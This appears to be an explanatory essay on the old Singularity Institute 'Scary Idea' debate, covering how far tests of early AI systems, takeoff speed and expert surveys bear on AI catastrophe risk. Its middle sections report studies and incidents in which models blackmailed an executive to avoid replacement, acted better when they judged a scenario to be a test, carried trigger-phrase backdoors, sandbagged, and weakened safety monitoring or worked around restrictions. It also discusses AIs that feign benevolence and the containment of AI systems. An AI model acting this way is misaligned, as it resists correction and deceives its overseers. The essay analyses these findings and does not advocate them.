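An expected-value argument lowers the standard of proof for those who warn of disaster, but it doesn't remove the burden. People then have to argue about the probabilities and what would happen under each option. One participant doubted that anyone in the Institute was relying on uncertainty alone, because people there claimed to have good reasons for thinking Friendliness was hard. Those reasons would have to support the probability estimate. If nobody can tell whether a project raises or lowers the total risk, multiplying by a larger loss doesn't help, and people have to rely on a presumption about who may act in the meantime.

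## Could experiments with early systems supply the missing evidence?

When people can't tell whether a project would make the world safer, they can argue about who may act in the meantime, or they can try to find out more. Goertzel wanted to find out more. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he doubted that theory alone was the best way to work on the ethics of AGI, and proposed a plan with four steps:

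1. Build some early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers.
2. Study their ethics as well as how they think.
3. Combine the results with conceptual work to form a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics.
4. Let humanity decide together what to do next, which might be to build a superhuman AI, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to keep dangerous technologies in check.

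He thought that most AI researchers and futurists already agreed, at least implicitly, that something like this was sensible.

Goertzel and Pitt later described a possible version of the second step, in which people playing a computer game would teach a character controlled by OpenCog. The character would talk to them, watch how they treated each other, and notice who got rewarded or scolded. A researcher could then check, for example, whether a character that had learned to share with its teacher would also share with a stranger.

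In 2012 this work had hardly begun. The characters' goals included keeping up their energy and seeking company, and Goertzel and Pitt admitted that they hadn't chosen these goals to promote friendliness. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser that year, Goertzel estimated that his team had implemented about half of the OpenCog design. He expected the finished system to be a "sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that people would have to educate.

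### Putting off the burden

Goertzel's plan postpones the burden of proof without assigning it to either side. Nobody has to show today that a superhuman AGI would be safe or that it would be deadly, because nobody is deciding today whether to build one, and people will know much more when they do decide. The plan is attractive if you think, as Goertzel did, that both sides are guessing.

Under Goertzel's plan, the builder keeps building while the evidence is gathered, so he gets the benefit of the doubt for the first three steps. Goertzel also didn't specify which results would count against continuing, whereas researchers testing a new drug usually write down beforehand what would make them stop the trial. If an AGI toddler lied to its teachers, Goertzel could treat this as a warning or as an ordinary part of growing up, and he would be tempted to choose the second.

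Somebody has to show that the first experiments are safe, and this can't wait until the end of the plan. The Institute's supporters thought an early system might take off while people were still studying it, and then the evidence would come too late to be useful.

### Testing a program that might take off

In the LessWrong thread on *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the member who compared AGI to untested software said that people are bad at predicting how a complex program, even an accounting program, will behave in situations they hadn't considered. The member called it hubris "verging on sheer insanity" to assume that anyone could write a self-improving AGI that had no faults the first time it ran.

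One member of the thread was amazed that people who worried about faults seemed to be arguing against tests, and asked whether they were actual programmers. Another replied that they had nothing against testing in general, and that testing the parts of an AGI one at a time would be safe and helpful. But the second member added that no careful programmer ships a program after testing only its parts, and that running the whole AGI might set off a takeoff even in a test environment.

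The comparison with software supports both sides. It gives good reason to expect faults, but it also shows that programmers find most faults by running the program. When accounting software fails a test, the programmers lose an afternoon, but the Institute's supporters thought that a failed test of an AGI might kill everyone.

One critic replied that the machine didn't have to start without faults, since it could fix them during a "controlled ascent". But its ability to fix faults might also be faulty, and it might disagree with its makers about what counts as a fault. Somebody recalled a science fiction story in which the creator of an intelligent spaceship says the goal is to reach the stars but sets a course for a planet, and the ship corrects his mistake. A machine with the wrong goal has no reason to change it, so self-repair doesn't help with the most important fault. People could still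 fix that fault themselves, as long as they could switch the machine off.

The same critic thought it was a fallacy to suppose that people could build an intelligent machine but not a test harness to hold it. He expected someone to bring up the AI-box experiment, a role-playing game in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out, and said nobody would really give one person the key and let the machine chat with him. This is a fair objection, since banks don't let one clerk open the vault alone. But a harness is much easier to trust when the machine inside is less intelligent than the people who designed the harness.

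Another member took this further, expecting that it would take a long time to build a computer that could do what a mouse can do, and that the work would be harmless and very interesting. That seems right, but we wouldn't learn much from an artificial mouse about how an artificial genius would treat people. The safer an experiment is, the less it reveals about the danger, and the Institute's supporters didn't want anyone to run the most revealing ones.

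The member who wanted to withhold free self-modification until there was a proof summed up the compromise as "Open loop until we have a proof". The AI would write a better version of its own code, and the researchers would decide whether to run it. The member was fairly confident that a runaway was impossible until an AI was well past the cleverest humans. Someone else asked how researchers could study self-improvement this way if nothing interesting was likely to happen until after many rounds. The first member instead expected big early gains from the easy improvements, then slower progress unless the AI also controlled the factories that made its hardware.

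Researchers who approve each change can watch the big gains happen one by one if those gains come early. But if they come late and suddenly, a long series of early rounds with only small gains would reassure everyone just before the dangerous round.

### Gradual or sudden

The dispute about testing depends on whether danger appears gradually or suddenly. Suppose researchers need six months to test a system, find its faults and fix them. If it takes ten years to get from an artificial toddler to a superhuman machine, they can do this about 20 times. If it takes a week, they can't do it even once and will have to rely on what they learned from the toddler.

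Goertzel expected somewhat gradual progress toward a system capable of hard takeoff. On that view, experiments are the best evidence anyone can get, and a theory of friendliness worked out before there are AGIs to study is mostly speculation.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set out the Institute's view that the first AI able to do AI research as well as humans might become superintelligent before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures. One of their reasons was that computers might keep getting cheaper while people struggled with the software, so that whoever finally wrote it could run a great many fast copies at once. If they are right, people have to work out how to make an AGI safe before they have one to experiment on, using arguments and mathematics.

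Each side's standard of evidence therefore depended on its forecast. Goertzel assumed there would be time to collect the data he said theory needed. The Institute's supporters said a test would come too late because they assumed a sudden takeoff, which was one of the premises Goertzel had asked them to defend. Neither side could use its standard of evidence to win the argument about takeoff speed without circular reasoning.

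Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that it would get easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, which is a point in Goertzel's favour. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that, depending on how fast the field moved, researchers might not have time to revise their ideas before AGI reached human level. They also hoped that a community of AGIs could correct any member that went wrong, but said this would not protect against one that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

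The sudden view still has defenders. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future kind of AI could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent with between zero and 30 person-years of research, so a team of 30 might do it in a year. Nobody would have put such a system to use before it could take over. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual and "wildly different" from what has happened with language models. If the essay is right, experiments on language models may be experiments on the wrong kind of AI. The position is coherent, but it places the danger in a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, so today's evidence can do little to support or refute it.

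### What a good result is worth

Suppose an early system has behaved well in every test. Arbital's *Context disaster* compares such testing to drawing items at random from a barrel. You learn what the rest of that barrel is like, but you get no such guarantee about a different barrel.

For example, if a system does nothing wrong in 1,000 tasks chosen at random, its makers can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than 0.3% of tasks chosen the same way. That estimate doesn't cover tasks the system has never been able to attempt, such as copying itself to a computer its makers don't control. In an old and possibly untrue story, a neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs had learned to detect the time of day instead.

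Tests can still provide some evidence. According to Arbital, you can learn something about one barrel from another if the two are similar. People rely on such similarities all the time. For example, a pilot who has trained in a good simulator is more likely to fly safely than one who hasn't. The value of the tests depends on how much changes as the system becomes more intelligent.

Yudkowsky and colleagues had a more worrying reason to expect a change. An AI with bad goals might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because its makers would destroy it if they knew. A clever enough AI would pass every test this way, but a failed test would still be evidence of danger, since a friendly AI has no reason to fake failure. Early tests are therefore better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. But a toddler-level AI would probably be a poor liar, so researchers might catch it while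 it was still learning to deceive them, if that stage lasted long enough.

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger (2015) argues that nobody can predict how an adaptive system will behave in the long term in a complex and unknown world, even with its full source code, and that whether it becomes a "good citizen" will depend largely on its upbringing. If so, good early behavior by an AGI raised like a child is weak evidence of how it will behave after ten more years of experience, or of how another AGI with different teachers will behave.

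### Experiments on language models

Nobody built the toddler-like AI systems Goertzel proposed on the scale he had hoped for, but by 2025 researchers could experiment on language models that held conversations, wrote programs and carried out tasks as agents. Some of these experiments closely resembled the ethical studies he had proposed.

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, gave 16 leading models control of the email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers knew of no model that had done this in real use.

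The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. This makes tests less reliable, because a model that behaves better when it concludes it is being tested will look safer than it is.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a fault that few people would have thought to look for. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security weaknesses and didn't tell the user. On eight questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned, and some recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Models trained on control examples, in which the user asked for insecure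 code for a computer security class, almost never gave misaligned answers either, so the insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the change.

Researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Its answers to other kinds of requests were misaligned almost only when the phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have judged the model safe.

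In a third experiment, described in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written rules against deceiving people. They then tested the models in situations unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly doing badly on a test, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the training also made the models more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers found that noticing this made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

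These experiments support Goertzel on an important point. Researchers learned things about how AI systems behave that nobody had worked out from theory, and did so while the systems were weak enough to study safely. The member who warned about untested software was also right, since the faults were real and some appeared in areas far from those anyone had been working on.

In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported AI misbehaviour in real settings, not just in imaginary companies. By the middle of the month OpenAI had published 19 cases involving its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI then added two in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Anthropic, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions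 on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Some of Anthropic's incidents happened during tests and affected the world outside the laboratory, which people on LessWrong had feared in 2010 on a larger scale. These incidents count against the critic who thought that anyone able to build an intelligent machine could also build a harness to hold it. But no AI takeoff followed. People found out what had happened, although sometimes only months later, and changed their procedures, as Goertzel had expected.

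Progress so far looks more like Goertzel's forecast than the Institute's. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he now sees the early stages of recursive self-improvement in coding agents, because each generation helps people build the next. This is slower than a week-long takeoff, but people have started the process without the proof that the LessWrong member wanted to wait for.

None of this tests the claim about superhuman systems. People could switch off, retrain or replace every model in these studies, while the Scary Idea is about a machine that could stop people from doing so. A run of recoverable failures shows only that developers can recover from failures of that size. The blackmail experiment doesn't prove the Scary Idea either, because a model that sends a threatening email in a contrived scenario is very different from one that is able and determined to kill everybody.

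### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares dealt with this gap in their 2025 book. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which they argue that before a certain point, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After that point, it must never try to kill them, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try.

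They also thought that a language model's friendly manner was poor evidence of what went on inside it. Its makers had trained it until it sounded friendly, and many different goals could lead a machine to act that way.

Barnett and his co-authors, who run an AI company called Mechanize, asked why there should be a sharp line between before and after. They pointed out that Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. They argued that AIs will pass through the same range, so people will see and correct problems along the way. They added that OpenAI's models had become far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

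This is a good argument against anyone who assumes that the change must be sudden. But a gradual change helps only if the problems appear partway through and people act on them. Yudkowsky and Soares compared AIs to captive dragons, which might grow up slowly and still roast their owners once they were big enough. Barnett and colleagues replied that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. Their own example has a weakness too, because nearly everyone at Microsoft would refuse to help wipe out humanity, and the dispute is about whether an AI would refuse.

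Barnett and colleagues objected mainly to the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares had given that AIs have "alien drives". That evidence was a list of real cases, including blackmail in experiments, cheating on programming tasks and flattery of users. Barnett and colleagues replied that humans do all of these things. They also said that if friendly behaviour never counts in an AI's favour, you could as easily suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone.

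The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know a great deal about colleagues, including how rarely they poison people, but have no such record for superhuman machines. A drive doesn't have to be alien to be dangerous. One reader remarked that a human who became superintelligent might well be a disaster, simply because he would want things other people don't.

The complaint about one-sidedness is harder to answer. It is reasonable to learn more from a model's bad behaviour than from its good behaviour, since its makers trained it to seem good. But someone who discounts the good behaviour should say what would change their mind. Another reader defended the book by saying that logical arguments are also evidence, that some dangers may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that when researchers produce dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, people dismiss it as artificial.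 These points may all be true, and they explain why the evidence is hard to get, but the claim that "everyone dies" still needs just as much of it.

People who expect a sudden takeoff can make forecasts that could turn out wrong. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, one of them imagined an AGI that could pass for human in an hour-long conversation, even if the examiner tested every ability that can be tested in that time. The writer would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as usual two years later, and thought an AI would have to be superhuman to pass. By the end of 2026, AI models could do many tasks that take a skilled person a day, and life was going on. A determined examiner might still have been able to tell that the models weren't human, so the forecast hadn't clearly failed. But it gave both sides something to watch for before the point when, if Yudkowsky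 and Soares are right, evidence would come too late to help.

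## Did the disagreement of other experts count against the claim?

People who couldn't test the Scary Idea themselves could still ask what informed people thought of it. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel wrote that most other knowledgeable futurists who had had close contact with the Institute's perspective didn't accept the idea. He named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Three days later, in *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, XiXiDu asked the Institute to explain why they disagreed. He added Goertzel and the science fiction writer Greg Egan to the list, and said the overwhelming majority of AI scientists disagreed too.

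Goertzel's count leaves out some of the people the Institute persuaded. Someone who found the Institute's arguments convincing was quite likely to join or donate, and would then no longer be one of the "other" futurists. A commenter under Hanson's post, for example, said he had held the critics' position for years before accepting the Institute's.

### Hanson, Bostrom and Kurzweil

Hanson belongs on the list, although he expected a kind of fast takeoff to unfriendly AI and so shared more of the Institute's forecast than Goertzel did. In *Goertzel on Friendly AI* he thought that even if a single machine suddenly took over, there was only a remote chance that a provably friendly design could restrain it, and an even smaller chance that the design would come from a small team working in secret. He was also fairly relaxed about the outcome, since he thought it "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants'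 values drift away from ours, as ours have from our ancestors'. He accepted part of the factual claim, but he never said that people would die out, and he did not accept the demand for action.

In 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called Yudkowsky's case for early work "perfectly plausible" if you accept a sudden takeoff in one place, but thought people overestimated the chance of that. Without such a takeoff, he would wait. He compared early work on AI to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. The comparison depends on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

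It is harder to tell whether Bostrom disagreed. One LessWrong member had read most of his papers and couldn't recall any disagreement with Yudkowsky. Another remembered Bostrom putting the chance of AI by 2100 near 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 20% if AI arrived by then. Even if this second-hand report is accurate, it doesn't show whether he rejected the Scary Idea. The 20% allows for whatever precautions people might take, while the Scary Idea is about AGI without a safe design. If Bostrom thought there was an 80% chance that people would solve the safety problem first, and a 90% chance of catastrophe if they didn't, his overall estimate would be 18%, and he would still believe the Scary Idea.

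His own writings make his position clearer. In a 2002 essay on existential risks, he ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways the world might end suddenly, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. A year later, in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", he warned that a well-meaning team could make a mistake in a machine's goals and end up with one that turns the Earth into paperclips. He wanted a superintelligence's top goal to be friendliness. But he also argued that a superintelligence could protect people from other technologies, and concluded that the safest course was probably to build one as soon as possible, "with great care".

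Bostrom's warning sounds like Yudkowsky's view, but his advice about speed sounds like Goertzel's. He didn't say in either essay that a project without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone. So Goertzel could fairly say that Bostrom hadn't endorsed the Scary Idea in print, but not that Bostrom had considered and rejected it.

Kurzweil advised the Institute, so he had certainly heard its views. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that no protection against strong AI could be absolute, because a greater intelligence would find a way round any safeguard designed by a lesser one. He was hopeful anyway, mainly because he expected people to merge with their machines. He also thought that an open market, in which customers accept or reject each small advance, would give technology broadly human values. This view contradicts the Scary Idea, but because customers can reject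 an advance only if they survive it, his argument assumes the gradual progress that the Institute's supporters doubted.

The weight of three such opinions depends partly on whether they were reached independently and how they were selected. Suppose that six in ten informed outsiders would accept the Scary Idea if it were true, and two in ten if it were false. Each independent rejection then halves the odds that it is true. Someone who began at even odds would drop to about 11% after three independent rejections, but only to 33% if all three people were repeating the same reason. Each independent acceptance would triple the odds, so anyone who chooses which names to mention can push the result either way.

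### The particle collider

XiXiDu asked on LessWrong how people who knew less than Yudkowsky could tell whether to believe him. Someone answered, "Level up first." This person couldn't evaluate physics research, so they didn't try to work out which of it was correct by watching physicists argue.

XiXiDu replied with the case of a politician who must decide whether to fund a particle accelerator or an AGI project and has no time to level up. A fringe group says the accelerator might destroy the world, and all the experts say there is no risk. XiXiDu asked whether the politician should trust the fringe group. "Level up first" is decent advice for a student, but a politician with a budget to vote on can't follow it. If nothing else is known, a whole profession is more likely to be right than a small group.

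The comparison was topical because, before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, and two of them sued to stop it. The physicists published safety assessments rather than simply relying on their authority as experts. The main argument in a 2008 review was that particles from space have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with at least as much energy as the collider could produce. The reviewers estimated that these particles had already produced as many collisions on Earth as about 100,000 of the collider's entire research programmes would.

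A critic could object that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly through the Earth, whereas some made by the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Two physicists answered this in a separate paper by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which still exist even though they are dense enough to stop such black holes.

Most of the reviewers worked for the laboratory that ran the collider, so they had an interest in the answer. That mattered less because other physicists could check the calculation, and a layman can follow its outline. Expert reviews can still be wrong. In 2010 Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, the chance of a mistake in their argument may be far larger than the risk itself. But the calculation would have given the politician better evidence than a count of experts' opinions.

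Nobody had produced anything similar for AGI in 2010. The nearest thing was the interim report of a panel of leading researchers convened in 2008 and 2009 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. The report expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale, though the panel's members wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex programs. This was roughly the profession's verdict XiXiDu was talking about. The report contained no calculation that an outsider could check, so the politician would have learned what the researchers thought but very little about whether they were right.

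The other candidates were no better suited. The Institute and Goertzel were the parties to the dispute. Bostrom's institute in Oxford was independent of both, but it was small and nobody there was building an AGI. More importantly, no panel on AGI would have had anything like the physicists' tested theory of particles or their natural experiment, which had run for billions of years.

XiXiDu suggested one natural experiment. If superhuman machines with strange goals tend to take over, then one that arose elsewhere should have spread across space and left visible traces, but astronomers see none. He thought this might mean that unfriendly AI wasn't the most worrying danger. But a friendly superintelligence might also spread, so the lack of traces is as much evidence against friendly machines as against unfriendly ones. It may only mean that nobody else has built either.

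### Ignorance, money and bias

One reason the Institute's defenders had for giving the dissenters little weight was that most AI researchers had never studied the question. This was probably true. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, later found that only 21% of the AI experts he surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the idea behind Omohundro's 2008 paper. An expert who has never heard of the argument can't have rejected it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the worry among well-read people may not have come from their reading.

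The reply also fails against the people Goertzel named. Hanson had spent weeks debating Yudkowsky in public. Study didn't generally bring people round to the Institute's view, either. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 answers at a conference in Oxford in January 2011. The average participant claimed to have given the subject something close to sustained study, and many gave a lot of weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Their opinions didn't differ noticeably between AI, philosophy and other fields. Years later, researchers got sceptics and worried people to examine the risk together, and neither group moved much towards the other.

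Another reason to discount AGI researchers' disagreement was that they had a stake in continuing their work. Goertzel clearly did, since he was trying to raise $25 million. But the Institute depended on donations from people who believed in the danger. One commenter on XiXiDu's post accused it of making "a song-and-dance about THE END OF THE WORLD" to attract attention and funding, and thought Hugo de Garis had done the same before it. Hanson was neither selling AGI nor raising money to prevent it.

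*Pacing the Frontier* carries some weight because people are more believable when they speak against their own interest. Its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, work for the companies that would have to slow down, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They warned of a "real risk" of losing control, which is a much weaker claim than the Scary Idea.

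The most elaborate explanation of the experts' disagreement came from a commenter on XiXiDu's post, who suggested a psychological cause. People who work on AGI face its difficulties every day, the commenter argued, and find it hard to accept that everything might become easy after the first working prototype, because that would make their own struggles look trivial. In the commenter's view, they therefore imagine something like the Manhattan Project, with plenty of money for safety, when they should imagine something like the Wright brothers at Kitty Hawk, with "a few guys in a basement" stumbling on the last insight.

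The diagnosis might fit some researchers, but it only matters if they are wrong about prototypes, and others in the thread thought they were right. They argued that the first version of an invention usually accomplishes little and that decades of improvement follow. They said this held even for machine tools and computers, which people use to make better machine tools and computers. Someone replied that Kitty Hawk would have been different if aeroplanes were as good at designing aeroplanes as they are at flying. This exchange was about AI rather than the researchers, and it was more useful than the diagnosis that prompted it.

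Goertzel could make the same charge against his critics, because emotional bias can explain belief as easily as doubt. A vivid danger tends to seem probable, and people who have given a cause their savings or years of their lives don't like to find that it was a mistake. Someone also said that XiXiDu's reluctance to accept the Institute's answer while Goertzel rejected it was a sign of "motivated cognition", or reasoning towards the conclusion he wanted. Another member objected that people are often wrong about each other's motives, and that a wrong guess gives the target one more reason to stop listening. People can also hold a true belief for a bad reason. If a cigarette company's scientist says that some other product causes cancer, his employer's interests are a reason to check his data, but only the data can show that he is wrong.

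### Asking the researchers

A survey at least stops anyone from choosing which experts to cite, and Goertzel had already helped carry one out. In March 2009 he, his father Ted and Seth Baum questioned 21 people at an AGI conference in Washington. They published the full results in *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). Eleven participants were academics, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median participant gave AI an even chance of passing a Turing test by 2040, which would mean conversing well enough to pass for human.

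The participants also estimated the chance that the first such machine would have a bad outcome for humanity with each of three possible builders: an open-source project, the American military and a private company. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article published that February, reported that their answers "diverged wildly". Four of the 21 put the chance above 60% whoever built it. Some worried about the machine itself and others about the people who would control it.

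Eight months before he wrote his post, Goertzel knew that almost a fifth of a small group of his colleagues, though only four people, thought AGI would probably turn out badly. This doesn't show that any of them believed the Scary Idea, since a bad outcome needn't be extinction, but it does show that serious worry wasn't confined to the Institute. The sample was also skewed, since people who attend a conference on AGI are likely to expect it sooner than other researchers do.

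Later surveys were much larger. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They put three versions of a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to different groups, and the median answers were 5% or 10%. For the version that most people received, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% across 1,321 answers. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high figures. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event on the subject put a similar question to their audience, the median answer was around 50%.

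These researchers didn't accept the Scary Idea, at least as a forecast. 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Only 671 of them were asked about other people's concerns over future AI, and 55% of those who answered thought the concerns were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research. But they were more worried than the physicists in XiXiDu's comparison. Nobody would have switched on the collider if the typical particle physicist had given it a 5% chance of causing something as bad as extinction, and nearly half of the optimists about AI gave such an outcome at least that chance.

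It is less clear how far to trust the numbers. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The respondents' aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every job until 2116, although a job is a collection of tasks. Hanson had noticed a similar gap in an earlier survey and took it as a reason not to believe the dates. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among people with good forecasting records and 3% among AI experts.

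The 2023 figures were still the standard ones three years later. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models to the same question with those of the 1,321 humans. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement adds little evidence. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a bigger survey, in which more than 4,000 researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. The centre reports that existential threats were not their main worry. This is compatible with the earlier results, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

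Expert opinion on what to do has moved further. In September 2026, some of the field's best-known scientists warned that the world wasn't ready for an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, a view they could hold without thinking extinction likely.
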